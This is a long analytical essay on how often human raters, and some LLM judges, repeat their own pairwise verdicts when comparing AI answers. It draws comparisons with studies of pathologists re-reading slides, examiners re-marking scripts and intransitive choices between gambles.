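Zhao and colleagues checked votes from the wider scientific community without collecting repeat judgements. Three of them each assessed whether 50 votes were reasonable. They could not assess 17 of the 150 because the subject was too unfamiliar. Of the other 133, they considered 98 (74%) clearly reasonable and 12 (9%) wrong. They found the remaining 23 (17%) acceptable but could also have justified a different vote. Only one reviewer assessed each vote, and the reviewer knew how the person had voted, which probably made the vote easier to accept.

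The 94% is more surprising given those 23 debatable votes. If raters had guessed on 17% of pairs, they would have reversed about 9% of their verdicts, but only 6% changed in the repeat test. The comparison is loose because the two samples came from different groups of people. Still, it suggests that SciArena's experts repeated their choices even when either answer was defensible, whether because their preferences were stable or because they remembered their earlier choices.

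### Why one group was so much steadier

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even allowing generously for repeated results from the same people, the upper end of the interval for the 68% is about 81%, well below SciArena's figure. But the studies also differ in almost every other respect.

| | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | ChatGPT users recruited on Prolific | Graduate researchers |
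| Preparation | Written instructions | One hour of training |
| Question | Which answer would you prefer to receive? | Which answer best meets your need for information? |
| Writers of the two answers | The same model, with and without memory | Two randomly chosen models |
| Interval | Three days | At least two weeks |
| Comparisons repeated | 75 | Up to 400 |
| Options | Five, with a tie in the middle | A, B, tie, both bad |
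| Ties in the main data | 18% | 8%, plus 3% "both bad" |
| Same verdict on the repeat | 68% | 94% |

The interval between judgements is the easiest explanation to rule out. People generally become less consistent as the wait grows, but SciArena's raters waited longer and changed their judgements less often.

A second possible explanation is that the personalised answers were more evenly matched. Zhao and colleagues paired models at random, and some pairings were lopsided. The best and worst models on their leaderboard were 322 points apart, which on the usual scale for such ratings means the stronger one would get about 86% of the votes. But with a gap of 80 points it would get only 61%, so many of the pairs must have been fairly even. In the personalisation study, the same model wrote both answers, but software had first selected the pairs that differed most because of the stored memories.

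The participants' own ratings are a better guide to how close the answers were. When participants had called one answer "much better", they repeated the preference only 74% of the time. Allowing for several pairs per person, the interval runs from about 55% to 87%, which is still below SciArena's figure. So closeness, at least as participants perceived it, may explain some of the difference but doesn't explain all of it.

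Ties could account for more. People who used the middle option often in the main data could have moved to it the second time without reversing anything. For their reversal rate to fall to 6%, 19 or 20 of the 24 changes would have to be ties, which is about a quarter of all the repeats, compared with 18% ties in the main data. This isn't impossible, but ties at the usual rate would still leave a reversal rate more than twice SciArena's maximum. A table of first verdicts against second verdicts would show how many of the changes were reversals.

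That leaves expertise, training and effort, whose effects can't be separated using these two studies because the SciArena raters had all three advantages at once. The personalisation study's whole task on Prolific was meant to take about half an hour, which left at most about two minutes for each of the 15 pairs. Abercrombie and colleagues also recruited on Prolific and found 74.2% self-agreement, close to the personalisation study's result. They cite an earlier experiment on hate speech, run on the same platform with a similar interval, in which raters repeated 74.5% of their labels. But Abercrombie and colleagues had picked contentious items, which may have made their figure unusually low, so these results don't establish that paid participants recruited online repeat their judgements about 70% to 75% of the time whatever the task.

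Expertise may matter mainly because it gives raters reasons they can check again. A linguist who rejects an answer because it misreports a paper can find the same mistake two weeks later. The participants were also experts in one sense, since they knew best which answer they would like to receive, but someone who mildly prefers a friendlier schedule has nothing to look up. Zhao and colleagues found that answers were more likely to win when their citations supported the text and less likely when the citations were irrelevant or contradictory, which fits with raters applying a test they could repeat.

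Memory could produce the same pattern. A rater who spent a long time on an answer may remember the verdict or the reason for it, even after two weeks. Self-agreement alone can't distinguish an expert who finds the mistake again from one who remembers finding it, because both give the same vote. The researchers could have asked raters on the second visit whether they recognised each pair, then compared self-agreement on the recognised pairs with self-agreement on the rest.

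To separate the effect of expertise from that of the material, researchers would need to give the same pairs to both kinds of rater, or have one group of raters judge both kinds of pair. To test the effect of training, they would need to train a random half of the raters. Without such tests, it would be unsafe to apply either figure to a new benchmark just because its raters are experts or its answers are long.

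### Second opinions from somebody else

Other recent projects usually check human verdicts by asking a different person. For computer code, *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes one of the more thorough checks. The researchers gave 470 randomly chosen comparisons to two programmers with more than five years' experience. The programmers had to run all the code, try out the results and vote within ten minutes, without knowing which models had written the code. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

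In a simple model where each rater has a settled preference and makes random errors, these figures put a lower limit on average self-agreement. Random errors lower both self-agreement and agreement between raters, but differences in taste lower only agreement between raters. Two programmers who agree 83% of the time might have identical tastes and each repeat about 83% of their own votes, or they might always repeat their votes but prefer different answers on 17% of pairs.

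Raters who run code, unlike those who read written answers, may see different behaviour when they judge the same pair again. *BigCodeArena* reports that many disagreements arose when both programs ran successfully but handled inputs, error messages or user interaction differently. A rater who clicks a different button the second time may see a fault that didn't appear the first time. If the rater then changes their verdict, it would be unfair to call the new one an error, because it is based on new evidence.

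The limit is less useful when people disagree more. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on research ideas written by language models. When two of them judged the overall quality of the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. Almost any level of self-agreement is compatible with that figure. *Ideation Arena* also recalculated the leaderboard 200 times, each time with a random half of the raters, and the order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on particular raters, but little evidence of whether any one of them would vote the same way again.

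*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* includes repeat ratings by the same person, with the two answers in reversed order. Raters scored how similar the answers were rather than choosing a winner, and their repeat scores never moved by more than one point. Agreement between raters was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Raters therefore seem to have had fairly stable standards that differed from one another's. But the one-point allowance is generous, because two scores picked at random from a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

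### How rarely anyone checks

Researchers have measured self-agreement for longer in machine translation than in chatbot evaluation. More than half of the 56 papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review were about translation, mostly about people judging its quality. Thirteen were annual reports from WMT, a series of competitions in which research groups submit translation systems for comparison. The organisers published self-agreement every year from 2007 to 2018, and again in 2021.

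Elsewhere in language technology, researchers hardly ever ask raters to judge the same items again, although many of the papers in the library that Abercrombie and colleagues searched had no human labels to check. They ran their search in September 2022, before chatbot leaderboards became common, and a keyword search can miss studies that use another name for the measure, such as "self-consistency", the term Zhao and colleagues use. Even so, the search would have to have missed a great many papers for the practice to be common.

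Researchers who explained why they had collected repeat judgements usually mentioned quality control. None of the 56 papers suggested that a rater's inconsistency might be informative about the item. Abercrombie and colleagues think it could be, if self-agreement and inter-rater agreement are considered together. When raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, they probably hold different and equally legitimate views. When they agree neither with themselves nor with each other, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. SciArena's humanities questions are closer to the first case. The personalised answers can't be classified this way, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and no second rater judged the same answers.

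Their experiments did not bear the idea out. The 16 raters labelled short texts one at a time, with two or three options per task:

| Task | Same rater, twice | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

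Two language researchers then labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and their labels did not predict how consistent the raters had been. The scheme may be wrong, or 50 items per task and 16 people may be too few to test it. Either way, researchers can't yet tell from an item which kind of disagreement it will cause.

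The raters all changed their labels at similar rates, including on the two tasks that people tend to think of as objective. The least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent repeated 81.5%. Removing a few careless raters would therefore not have eliminated most of the changes.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes data on self-agreement as "completely missing from human annotations in existing benchmarks" for AI-written text. SciArena is a partial exception, since Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of the votes behind their benchmark, but the description fits the three benchmarks that Haldar and Hockenmaier used. In one of them, SummEval, experts scored summaries of news articles in two rounds. Kappa between the experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71, so some of them must have changed their scores. The published figures show how much agreement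 between experts increased, but not how much each expert's own scores changed.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also ran three LLM judges repeatedly on MT-bench, the set of chatbot conversations that Zheng and colleagues had used to compare LLM judges with people. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier call this kind of judge extremely volatile, but three verdicts are less likely to match than two. When the three verdicts are not all the same, at most one of the three possible pairs can match, so two runs agreed on average between 61% and 74% of the time. The figure for people in the personalisation study, 68%, is in the middle of that range.

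Qwen 3 and the human raters judged different answers, so this doesn't show that Qwen 3 is as consistent as a person. To find out, researchers would need to ask MT-bench's raters to judge the same conversations again. Only 761 of its roughly 2,400 conversations have verdicts from at least two people.

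## Swapped order and circular rankings

Feng and colleagues built Sage, a test suite that checks LLM judges for consistency, and also tried it on people. On the harder answers, human verdicts conflicted on a third of the pairs when the order was swapped. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is "an unreliable gold standard", but different people judged the two orders, so the one-third figure doesn't show how often anyone changed a verdict. SciArena's experts changed only 6% of their verdicts.

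### Sage's two measures

In Sage, a judge reads a question with several answers and compares every pair twice, once in each order. Each verdict is a win for one of the answers or a tie.

The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if answer *i* wins when it comes before answer *j*, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie. Swapping the answers should only change the sign, so a consistent judge has *y*ᵢⱼ = −*y*ⱼᵢ for every pair. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a conflict, just as two different winners do.

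The second measure, total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before all of them fitted one ranking, in which answers may share a place. Each pair supplies two verdicts, one per order. With three answers there are three pairs and six verdicts:

| Verdicts on A, B and C | Instability | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, in both orders | 0 | 0 |
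| The same, except that C beats A when C comes first | 1/3 | 1 |
| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in both orders | 0 | 2 |
| A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C, in both orders | 0 | 2 |
| The answer that comes first always wins | 1 | 3 |

The third row is a cycle. Reversing any one of its pairs produces a ranking, but this means changing two verdicts, because the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The fourth row isn't a cycle, but it also needs two changes to become a ranking. A rater might see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still notice the larger difference between A and C. No ranking allows this, because tied answers must get the same result against every other answer.

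Four answers form six pairs, and judging each pair in both orders gives twelve verdicts. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in both orders, and all three beat D, except that D beats C when D comes first. One pair in six has conflicting verdicts, so instability is 0.17. The violation score is 3 because one verdict must change to settle C against D and two must change to break the cycle.

A conflicting pair can also hide a cycle. In the second row of the table, A beats B, B beats C and, if only the verdict with C first is used, C beats A. The violation score does not count this cycle separately, because the single change that resolves the conflict between A and C also removes the cycle.

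### The human study

Sage has 650 questions, drawn from a benchmark for reward models and a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each question has two sets of six answers. For the easy set, six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote one answer each. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. "Easy" and "hard" describe how much the answers differ, not how difficult the question is. A reward model's scores for the answers varied less within the hard sets.

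Feng and colleagues also checked whether the hard set was hard just because of Gemini's style. They had another model, Qwen3 235B, write a parallel set of answers, and one LLM judge's consistency scores changed by only about 0.5%.

For the human study, 20 graduate students compared answers to a sample of 50 questions.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison | 7.3 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
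| Intra-pair instability | 0.145 | 0.332 |
| Total order violations per question | 2.239 | 6.523 |

Six answers make 15 pairs, or 30 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders. If the students covered all 50 questions in each set, they made 3,000 comparisons, which at these speeds would take about 440 hours, or 22 hours per student. Tiredness may have caused some of the inconsistency.

The rise from 0.145 to 0.332 is too large to be due to chance, and it fits the expectation that people's verdicts conflict more often when answers are close in quality. The kind of conflict is much less clear.

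### Why 0.332 is not a reversal rate

Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so that nobody could repeat a verdict from memory. They also never gave a student two pairs from the same question in a row. These precautions are sensible, but because no student judged the same pair twice, none could reverse their own verdict.

The 0.332 therefore combines lasting differences in taste between students, individual slips, any effect of answer position, and cases where one student called a tie and the other picked a winner. The published figures can't separate these. The reversal rate would be about 33% if the students had identical tastes, called no ties and differed only through slips, but it could be zero if they had firm and different preferences.

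In SciArena, two experts disagreed with each other on 18% of pairs, three times as often as an expert disagreed with their own earlier verdict.

Feng and colleagues fairly describe their design as capturing "the true stability of human consensus", but they did not test their later claim that human evaluators "struggle to maintain consistent preferences".

The same problem affects the comparison with LLM judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks steadier than the students, with an instability of 0.072 on the easy set and 0.250 on the hard one, but it judged both orders of each pair itself, whereas the students' two verdicts came from different people. A fairer test would give one order to Gemini and the other to a different model, or give both orders to the same student some weeks apart.

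### A cycle made by three consistent people

The violation score has the same weakness, because several students gave the 30 verdicts on each question. Suppose Ada ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo C, A, B. A researcher divides the six comparisons among them and, as in Sage, never gives both orders of a pair to the same person.

| Pair | One order | Swapped order |
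|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ada picks A | Cleo picks A |
| B and C | Ben picks B | Ada picks B |
| C and A | Cleo picks C | Ben picks C |

The pooled verdicts form a perfect cycle, with an instability of 0 and a violation score of 2, even though Ada, Ben and Cleo each follow a clear ranking every time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses the same three rankings to explain it. Transitivity is the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

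### How much of the violation score is left for cycles

Sage's two measures also overlap. A ranking can agree with at most one of two conflicting verdicts, so every pair with conflicting verdicts adds at least one violation. With 15 pairs per question, the violation score must be at least 15 times the instability. Feng and colleagues do not report the figures below, which are calculated from their published averages.

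| Judge and set | Violations | 15 × instability | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, easy | 2.239 | 2.175 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 1.091 | 1.080 | 0.011 |
| Students, hard | 6.523 | 4.980 | 1.543 |
| Qwen3 235B, hard | 5.183 | 4.965 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, hard | 7.756 | 6.900 | 0.856 |

On the easy set, conflicting pairs account for at least 97% of the students' violations. A cycle that holds in both orders adds two violations, so with only the remaining 0.064 violations per question, such cycles can occur in at most about 1 question in 30. The violation score on easy answers is therefore little more than the instability score multiplied by 15, and the two scores are not separate evidence of inconsistency.

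On the hard set, at least 76% of the students' violations come from conflicting pairs. The remaining 1.543 is larger than the remainder for any of the 13 LLM judges in the main comparison. Qwen3 235B had almost the same instability as the students, at 0.331, but its remainder was only 0.218.

One explanation is that people and models conflict in different ways. A model that leans towards the first answer will contradict itself when the answers are swapped, but this lean won't make it pick the worse answer in both orders. Two people who make mistakes independently will sometimes both pick the worse answer. Suppose all the students shared one ranking and each verdict had the same chance *e* of departing from it. Ignoring ties, 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.332 gives *e* ≈ 0.21, so both verdicts would be wrong on about 4.4% of pairs. This could leave up to 2 × 15 × 0.044 ≈ 1.3 violations per question beyond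 those from conflicting pairs. Differences in taste, or ties like those in the fourth row of the first table, could easily account for the rest, even if nobody in the study had circular preferences.

The exact averages also warrant some caution. Each question has a whole number of violations, so a plain average over 50 questions would be a multiple of 0.02, but neither 2.239 nor 6.523 is. This suggests that Feng and colleagues weighted the questions or used a different number of them. The minimum of 15 times the instability still holds if they averaged both measures the same way.

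### Position effects in human raters

Other studies better show how much position matters to people. If software places answers at random and position has no effect, each side should win about equally often. SciArena's votes split almost evenly between the two sides. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a dataset of 27,734 comparisons, people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. Three LLM judges all chose it more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time.

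An even split between first and second answers rules out a strong shared preference for one position, but individual raters can still have one. If half the raters favour the first answer when unsure and the other half favour the second, the totals will balance, but each rater would still tend to contradict themselves when the order is swapped.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that raters leaned towards the second answer. Three to five raters judged each pair and had to pick a winner unless neither answer was valid. After the researchers averaged the most similar verdicts for each pair, the second answer won 41.6% of pairs, the first won 36.5%, and the rest had no clear winner. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which went to the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and to the first in 14.8%.

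The second answer may have left a fresher impression, but Wang and colleagues warn that stronger models may have written it more often. The raters had also scored each answer for helpfulness. The second scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, a gap of about the same size. This could mean that the second answers were better, but the raters saw both answers while scoring them, so position could have influenced these scores too.

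The second answer won 53% of the pairs that had a winner, which is a small gap even if position caused all of it. If position only ever favoured the second answer, it would have decided about 7% of these verdicts. Position is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the students' 0.332, unless some students strongly favoured the first answer and others the second.

Showing the same pair again with the answers swapped is a more direct test. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the pairs this way. On average, the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases. Some questions were everyday ones, such as the difference between a debit card and a credit card, and the raters answered on smartphones, so the result is weak evidence of how consistently people judge long professional reports.

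In *PARIKSHA*, three people judged each pair and the majority decided, which makes verdicts steadier than a single rater's. If the 90% refers to these majority verdicts, individual raters may have been much less consistent. If raters make mistakes independently and there are no ties, majority verdicts that change on 10% of pairs could come from raters whose individual verdicts would each change on about 24%.

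### Counting one rater's cycles

To test whether a rater has circular preferences, researchers need that rater's own verdicts on every pair in a set, because pooled verdicts can't show this. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, proposed counting circular triads, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The count needs only the number of wins for each item. In any group of three that fits a ranking, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with *a* wins is the top item in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 such groups. Adding these up gives the number of groups that can be ranked, and the remaining groups must be circular:

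*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *a*(*a* − 1)/2

Four answers form four groups of three. If the answers have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, the one with 3 wins beats both others in three of those groups, so *d* = 4 − 3 = 1. The other three answers form the only circular group. Six answers form 20 groups of three, and wins of 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 give *d* = 20 − (10 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1. The highest possible *d* for six answers is 8.

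Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would make a quarter of the groups circular on average, or 5 of the 20. Finding only one circular group therefore suggests that the rater had a ranking in mind. But the test is useful only if the rater compares enough answers, because a coin-tosser produces no cycle in 75% of sets of three answers, 37.5% of sets of four and only about 2% of sets of six.

The number of cycles also depends heavily on how far apart the two answers in a slip are ranked. Suppose a rater ranks six answers from 1 to 6 and slips on one pair. A slip between answers 1 and 2 creates no cycles, because the verdicts still form a ranking with those two swapped. A slip between 1 and 3 creates one cycle, and a slip between 1 and 6 creates four. Raters are most likely to confuse answers that are close in rank, so the most common slips may create no cycles. A rater with no cycles could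 still reverse many verdicts when judging the same pairs again.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the same problem with 102 items. Reversing a single pair can create one cycle or 100, depending on how far apart the two items are in the ranking. An alternative measure is the smallest number of pairs that have to change to produce a ranking, which is 1 in both cases. Mass et al. (1995) call this number Slater's *i*, after work published in 1961. Sage's violation score is essentially the same measure, but it allows ties and uses two verdicts per pair.

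Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how often LLM judges violated transitivity when comparing answers from three models, averaging over both answer orders. GPT-4 Turbo did so on 4.0% of questions when the three models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21% to 23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% expected from random choices.

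### Do individuals have circular preferences?

Cycles can occur without slips. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to produce cycles reliably. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Regenwetter and colleagues later used an updated version. Its first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $26.60, and so on to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40.

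Neighbouring gambles have similar chances of winning, so a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize every time. This puts the first gamble above the second, the second above the third, and so on down to the fifth. But the chance of winning rises from 29% for the first gamble to 46% for the fifth, so the same person may decide that chance matters more when comparing those two and pick the fifth, which makes the preferences circular. Someone who followed this rule could make the same choice each time a pair was repeated, and the choices would still not form a ranking.

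Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to circular choices. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they picked more than half the time, and concluded from the resulting cycles that individuals could have circular preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues reply that a majority of one person's choices can mislead in the same way as a majority of several people's. A rater might care most about accuracy on one day, brevity on the next and sources on the third, and have the same rankings on those days as Ada, Ben and Cleo. Over many days, the rater would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majority preferences are circular, even though the rater has a ranking every day.

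They therefore propose a different test. If each choice comes from some ranking, even one that changes between choices, then for any three items

*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1

This is because A has to beat C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C. If each of those rankings holds 90% of the time, both must hold together at least 80% of the time. A person who picks A over C only 70% of the time fails the test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1, even though their majority preferences form a perfect ranking. The rater with changing priorities passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

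Observed proportions can also break this limit by chance. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke it at least once, but Regenwetter and colleagues applied a suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of them. They also ran an experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 results. Two were significant violations, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce up to about three at the usual 5% threshold.

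Counting circular triads would have suggested a different conclusion. For one set of gambles, a student passed the test perfectly even though 49 of their 200 groups of three were circular. One of the two significant violations had only 29 circular groups.

The student with 49 also shows a weakness in the test. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce about 50 circular triads, yet a coin-tosser passes easily because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So a pass shows only that changing rankings could explain the choices, and the person may never have had a ranking. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach, in which people draw a preference at random for each choice, with his true-and-error model, which also estimates how many choices are slips. That estimate can't be made from the proportions alone.

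Psychologists still disagree about Tversky's result. *Risky decision making* reports that recent replications did not reproduce his pattern, and accepts that a mixture of ordinary rankings could have produced his data. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many people whose majority preferences were circular in ways that a version of Tversky's theory predicts. Random slips don't easily explain circles that run in a predicted direction. But Regenwetter and colleagues don't accept circular majority preferences as proof that a person's preferences were circular on any one occasion.

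Regenwetter and colleagues also criticize the experiments for not allowing ties. People who see no real difference between two options will pick each about half the time, and a small sample of such choices can easily contain false cycles. The risk is similar when raters have to pick a winner between nearly equal AI answers, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Repeating Tversky's experiment with five AI answers instead of gambles would require 200 comparisons from each rater, which would take about 35 hours at the pace of Sage's hard set.

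## Repeated judgements in medicine, exam marking and choice experiments

Very few people have judged the same AI answers twice, but doctors, examiners and volunteers in gambling experiments have been repeating judgements for decades. Their results give a rough idea of how often a careful person changes a verdict, and SciArena's 94% self-agreement looks surprisingly high by comparison.

### Occasion noise

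In *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), "noise" means variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Occasion noise is variation within one person's judgements. A doctor or judge, for example, may decide differently in the morning than in the afternoon, or on Monday than on Wednesday. Social Science Space's *Daniel Kahneman on Noise* (2021) gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who, looking only at the print, calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another.

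Other noise comes from lasting differences between people. Kahneman told the American radio programme Science Friday that some judges are more severe overall than others, which he calls level noise. Judges also differ in whom they treat severely, which he calls pattern noise. For example, one may be harder on young defendants and another on old ones. Level noise matters little in pairwise judgements because they depend much less than scores do on how strict a rater is. Pattern noise matters much more because it includes lasting differences in taste.

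Nobody can spot noise in a single verdict, but researchers who know how often raters contradict themselves, and how often they contradict each other, can estimate how much of it is occasion noise. If verdicts are coded as 0 or 1, the chance that two verdicts on the same case differ is twice their variance. Two verdicts from one person differ only through occasion noise, while verdicts from two people also differ because the people do. So

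occasion noise's share of the variance = self-disagreement rate / disagreement rate between raters

SciArena's experts changed 6% of their own verdicts and disagreed with a second expert on 18%. Dividing the first figure by the second estimates the share of disagreement due to occasion noise, here about a third. The same ratio works with more than two options. It counts a lasting change of mind between the first and second judgements as occasion noise, and it is too low if raters remember their first verdicts.

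### Pathologists reading the same slide

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, had 118 American pathologists diagnose the same skin biopsies twice, at least eight months apart. The biopsies came from growths of pigment cells, which range from ordinary moles to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each pathologist re-examined 36 or 48 slides in a new order, without being told that they were repeats. Elmore and colleagues then sorted the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would require.

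| First diagnosis | Same pathologist, same class again | Another pathologist, same class |
|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the surface layer | 60% | 45% |
| IV: early invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% |
| V: more advanced invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% |
| All | 67% | 55% |

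Pathologists were much more consistent with themselves at the two ends of the scale than in the middle. This is partly because a slide in class II can be moved up or down on the second reading, while one in class I can only be moved up. Pathologists also used class II least often, so a slide put there by accident would probably be put in another class the second time. Even so, a self-agreement of 35% is low, and pathologists also disagreed with each other most on the classes where they contradicted themselves most.

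Elmore and colleagues published the full table of first diagnoses against second ones, so readers can calculate other figures. Of the 1,694 changes, 70% were to a neighbouring class. If the five classes are reduced to two, invasive melanoma or not, pathologists changed their answer on only 12% of the 5,112 repeats. Using fewer categories therefore raises the same pathologists' agreement with their first diagnoses of the same slides from 67% to 88%.

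The table also helps to rule out the explanation that the whole group became more cautious over the eight months. That would have made nearly all the changed diagnoses more serious, but 930 became more serious and 764 became less serious. Individual pathologists may still have drifted in opposite directions.

Two different pathologists disagreed about invasive melanoma 17% of the time. Occasion noise therefore accounts for about 12/17, or 71%, of the variance, and the figure for all five classes is 73%. Pattern noise can't be the main source of noise here, though Kahneman thinks it is in quite a few situations. The same calculation gives 66% to 85% for Abercrombie and colleagues' short-text tasks. SciArena is the exception, at one third. Its healthcare questions give 69%, close to the figure for the pathologists, but this is based on just 9 changed verdicts and 13 disagreements.

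In practice, pathologists can examine more slides, order further tests or ask a colleague. They also see far more ordinary moles, with about 83% of such biopsies in class I, compared with 10% in the study. Their everyday self-agreement is therefore probably higher than 67%. The study's large share of difficult slides makes it more relevant to AI evaluation, where developers also seek out close pairs.

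Breast biopsies show a similar pattern. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who reread the same material months later. They repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer, 84% of ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still inside the milk ducts) and only 53% of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

Pathologists are more consistent on narrow questions they have just learned to answer. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a training programme in which pathologists scored 15 samples on each of two days for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. On whether the score reached 1%, they gave the same answer in 95.9% of 4,441 repeats. With a cut-off of 50%, they did so in 91.4%. The 88% for invasive melanoma is a fairer comparison than the 67% for skin biopsies, because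 it also comes from a yes-or-no question. The PD-L1 figures are three to eight percentage points higher than that 88%, and the much shorter interval between scorings could explain some of the difference.

Medical labels for AI, like chatbot benchmarks, can lack repeat judgements by the same rater. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight experts to diagnose 792 suspicious growths, partly to provide reliable labels for diagnostic AI. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. On 72, no diagnosis got five votes, so the most experienced expert's diagnosis became the label. The skin biopsy results suggest that these are the cases where that expert would have been most likely to give a different diagnosis on another day. But each expert diagnosed each case only once, so nobody knows how often this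 would have happened.

### Examiners marking the same script

In the 1930s Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes investigated how much exam results depended on chance. The Spectator's *The Examiners Examined* (1936) describes how 14 experienced examiners marked 15 history scripts from the School Certificate, an exam for English pupils of about 16. They gave each script a mark out of 96 and a verdict of failure, pass or credit. Later they marked the same scripts again, with no trace of the earlier marking left on them. United Press Association's *Chance of Pass* gives the interval as 12 to 19 months.

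The examiners changed their verdict in 92 of 210 cases, or 44%. On average, each changed between six and seven verdicts out of 15, so the one the Spectator singles out for changing eight was hardly unusual. Kappa was about 0.34 if the examiners used the three verdicts equally often, and probably lower if they didn't. Their marking was still more consistent than random marking. Only nine verdicts moved between failure and credit, whereas random marking with equal use of the three verdicts would have produced about 47 such moves.

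The choice of scripts partly explains this poor record. All 15 had received the same moderate mark in the real exam, so Hartog and Rhodes had in effect excluded the obvious failures and credits, which examiners would have found easiest to recognise twice. Near a boundary, an examiner who takes off just two marks the second time may also turn a pass into a failure. But some of the changes were large, and one examiner's two marks for the same script were 30 apart.

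In their review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington trace doubts about the reliability of marking back to 1912. The alternatives they discuss include paired comparison of scripts, which applies Thurstone's old method to exams.

### What comparative judgement measures

Educational researchers now call this method comparative judgement. Markers read two essays at a time and choose the better one. Software then turns everyone's choices into a score for each essay, usually with the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. Chatbot leaderboards use the same design to score AI models instead of essays.

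Researchers usually report a coefficient called scale separation reliability:

SSR = (*V* − *E*) / *V*

Here *V* is the variance of the estimated scores and *E* is the average of their squared standard errors. A coefficient of 0.9 means that about 90% of the variance in scores reflects differences between the essays on the group's shared scale, and the other 10% is estimation error. If another group of similar markers compared the same essays equally often, its scores should be close to the first group's.

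It is tempting to read 0.9 as saying that markers are 90% consistent, but the coefficient depends heavily on how many comparisons the researchers collect. Suppose the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Two independent verdicts on a random pair would then conflict about 36% of the time. One comparison provides little information about an essay, but the information adds up:

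| Comparisons per essay | Approximate SSR | Conflict between two verdicts on a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.78 | 36% |
| 40 | 0.88 | 36% |

The markers in this example are equally erratic in all three rows. Like agreement between raters, the coefficient can't distinguish markers who change their minds from consistent markers who value different things in an essay.

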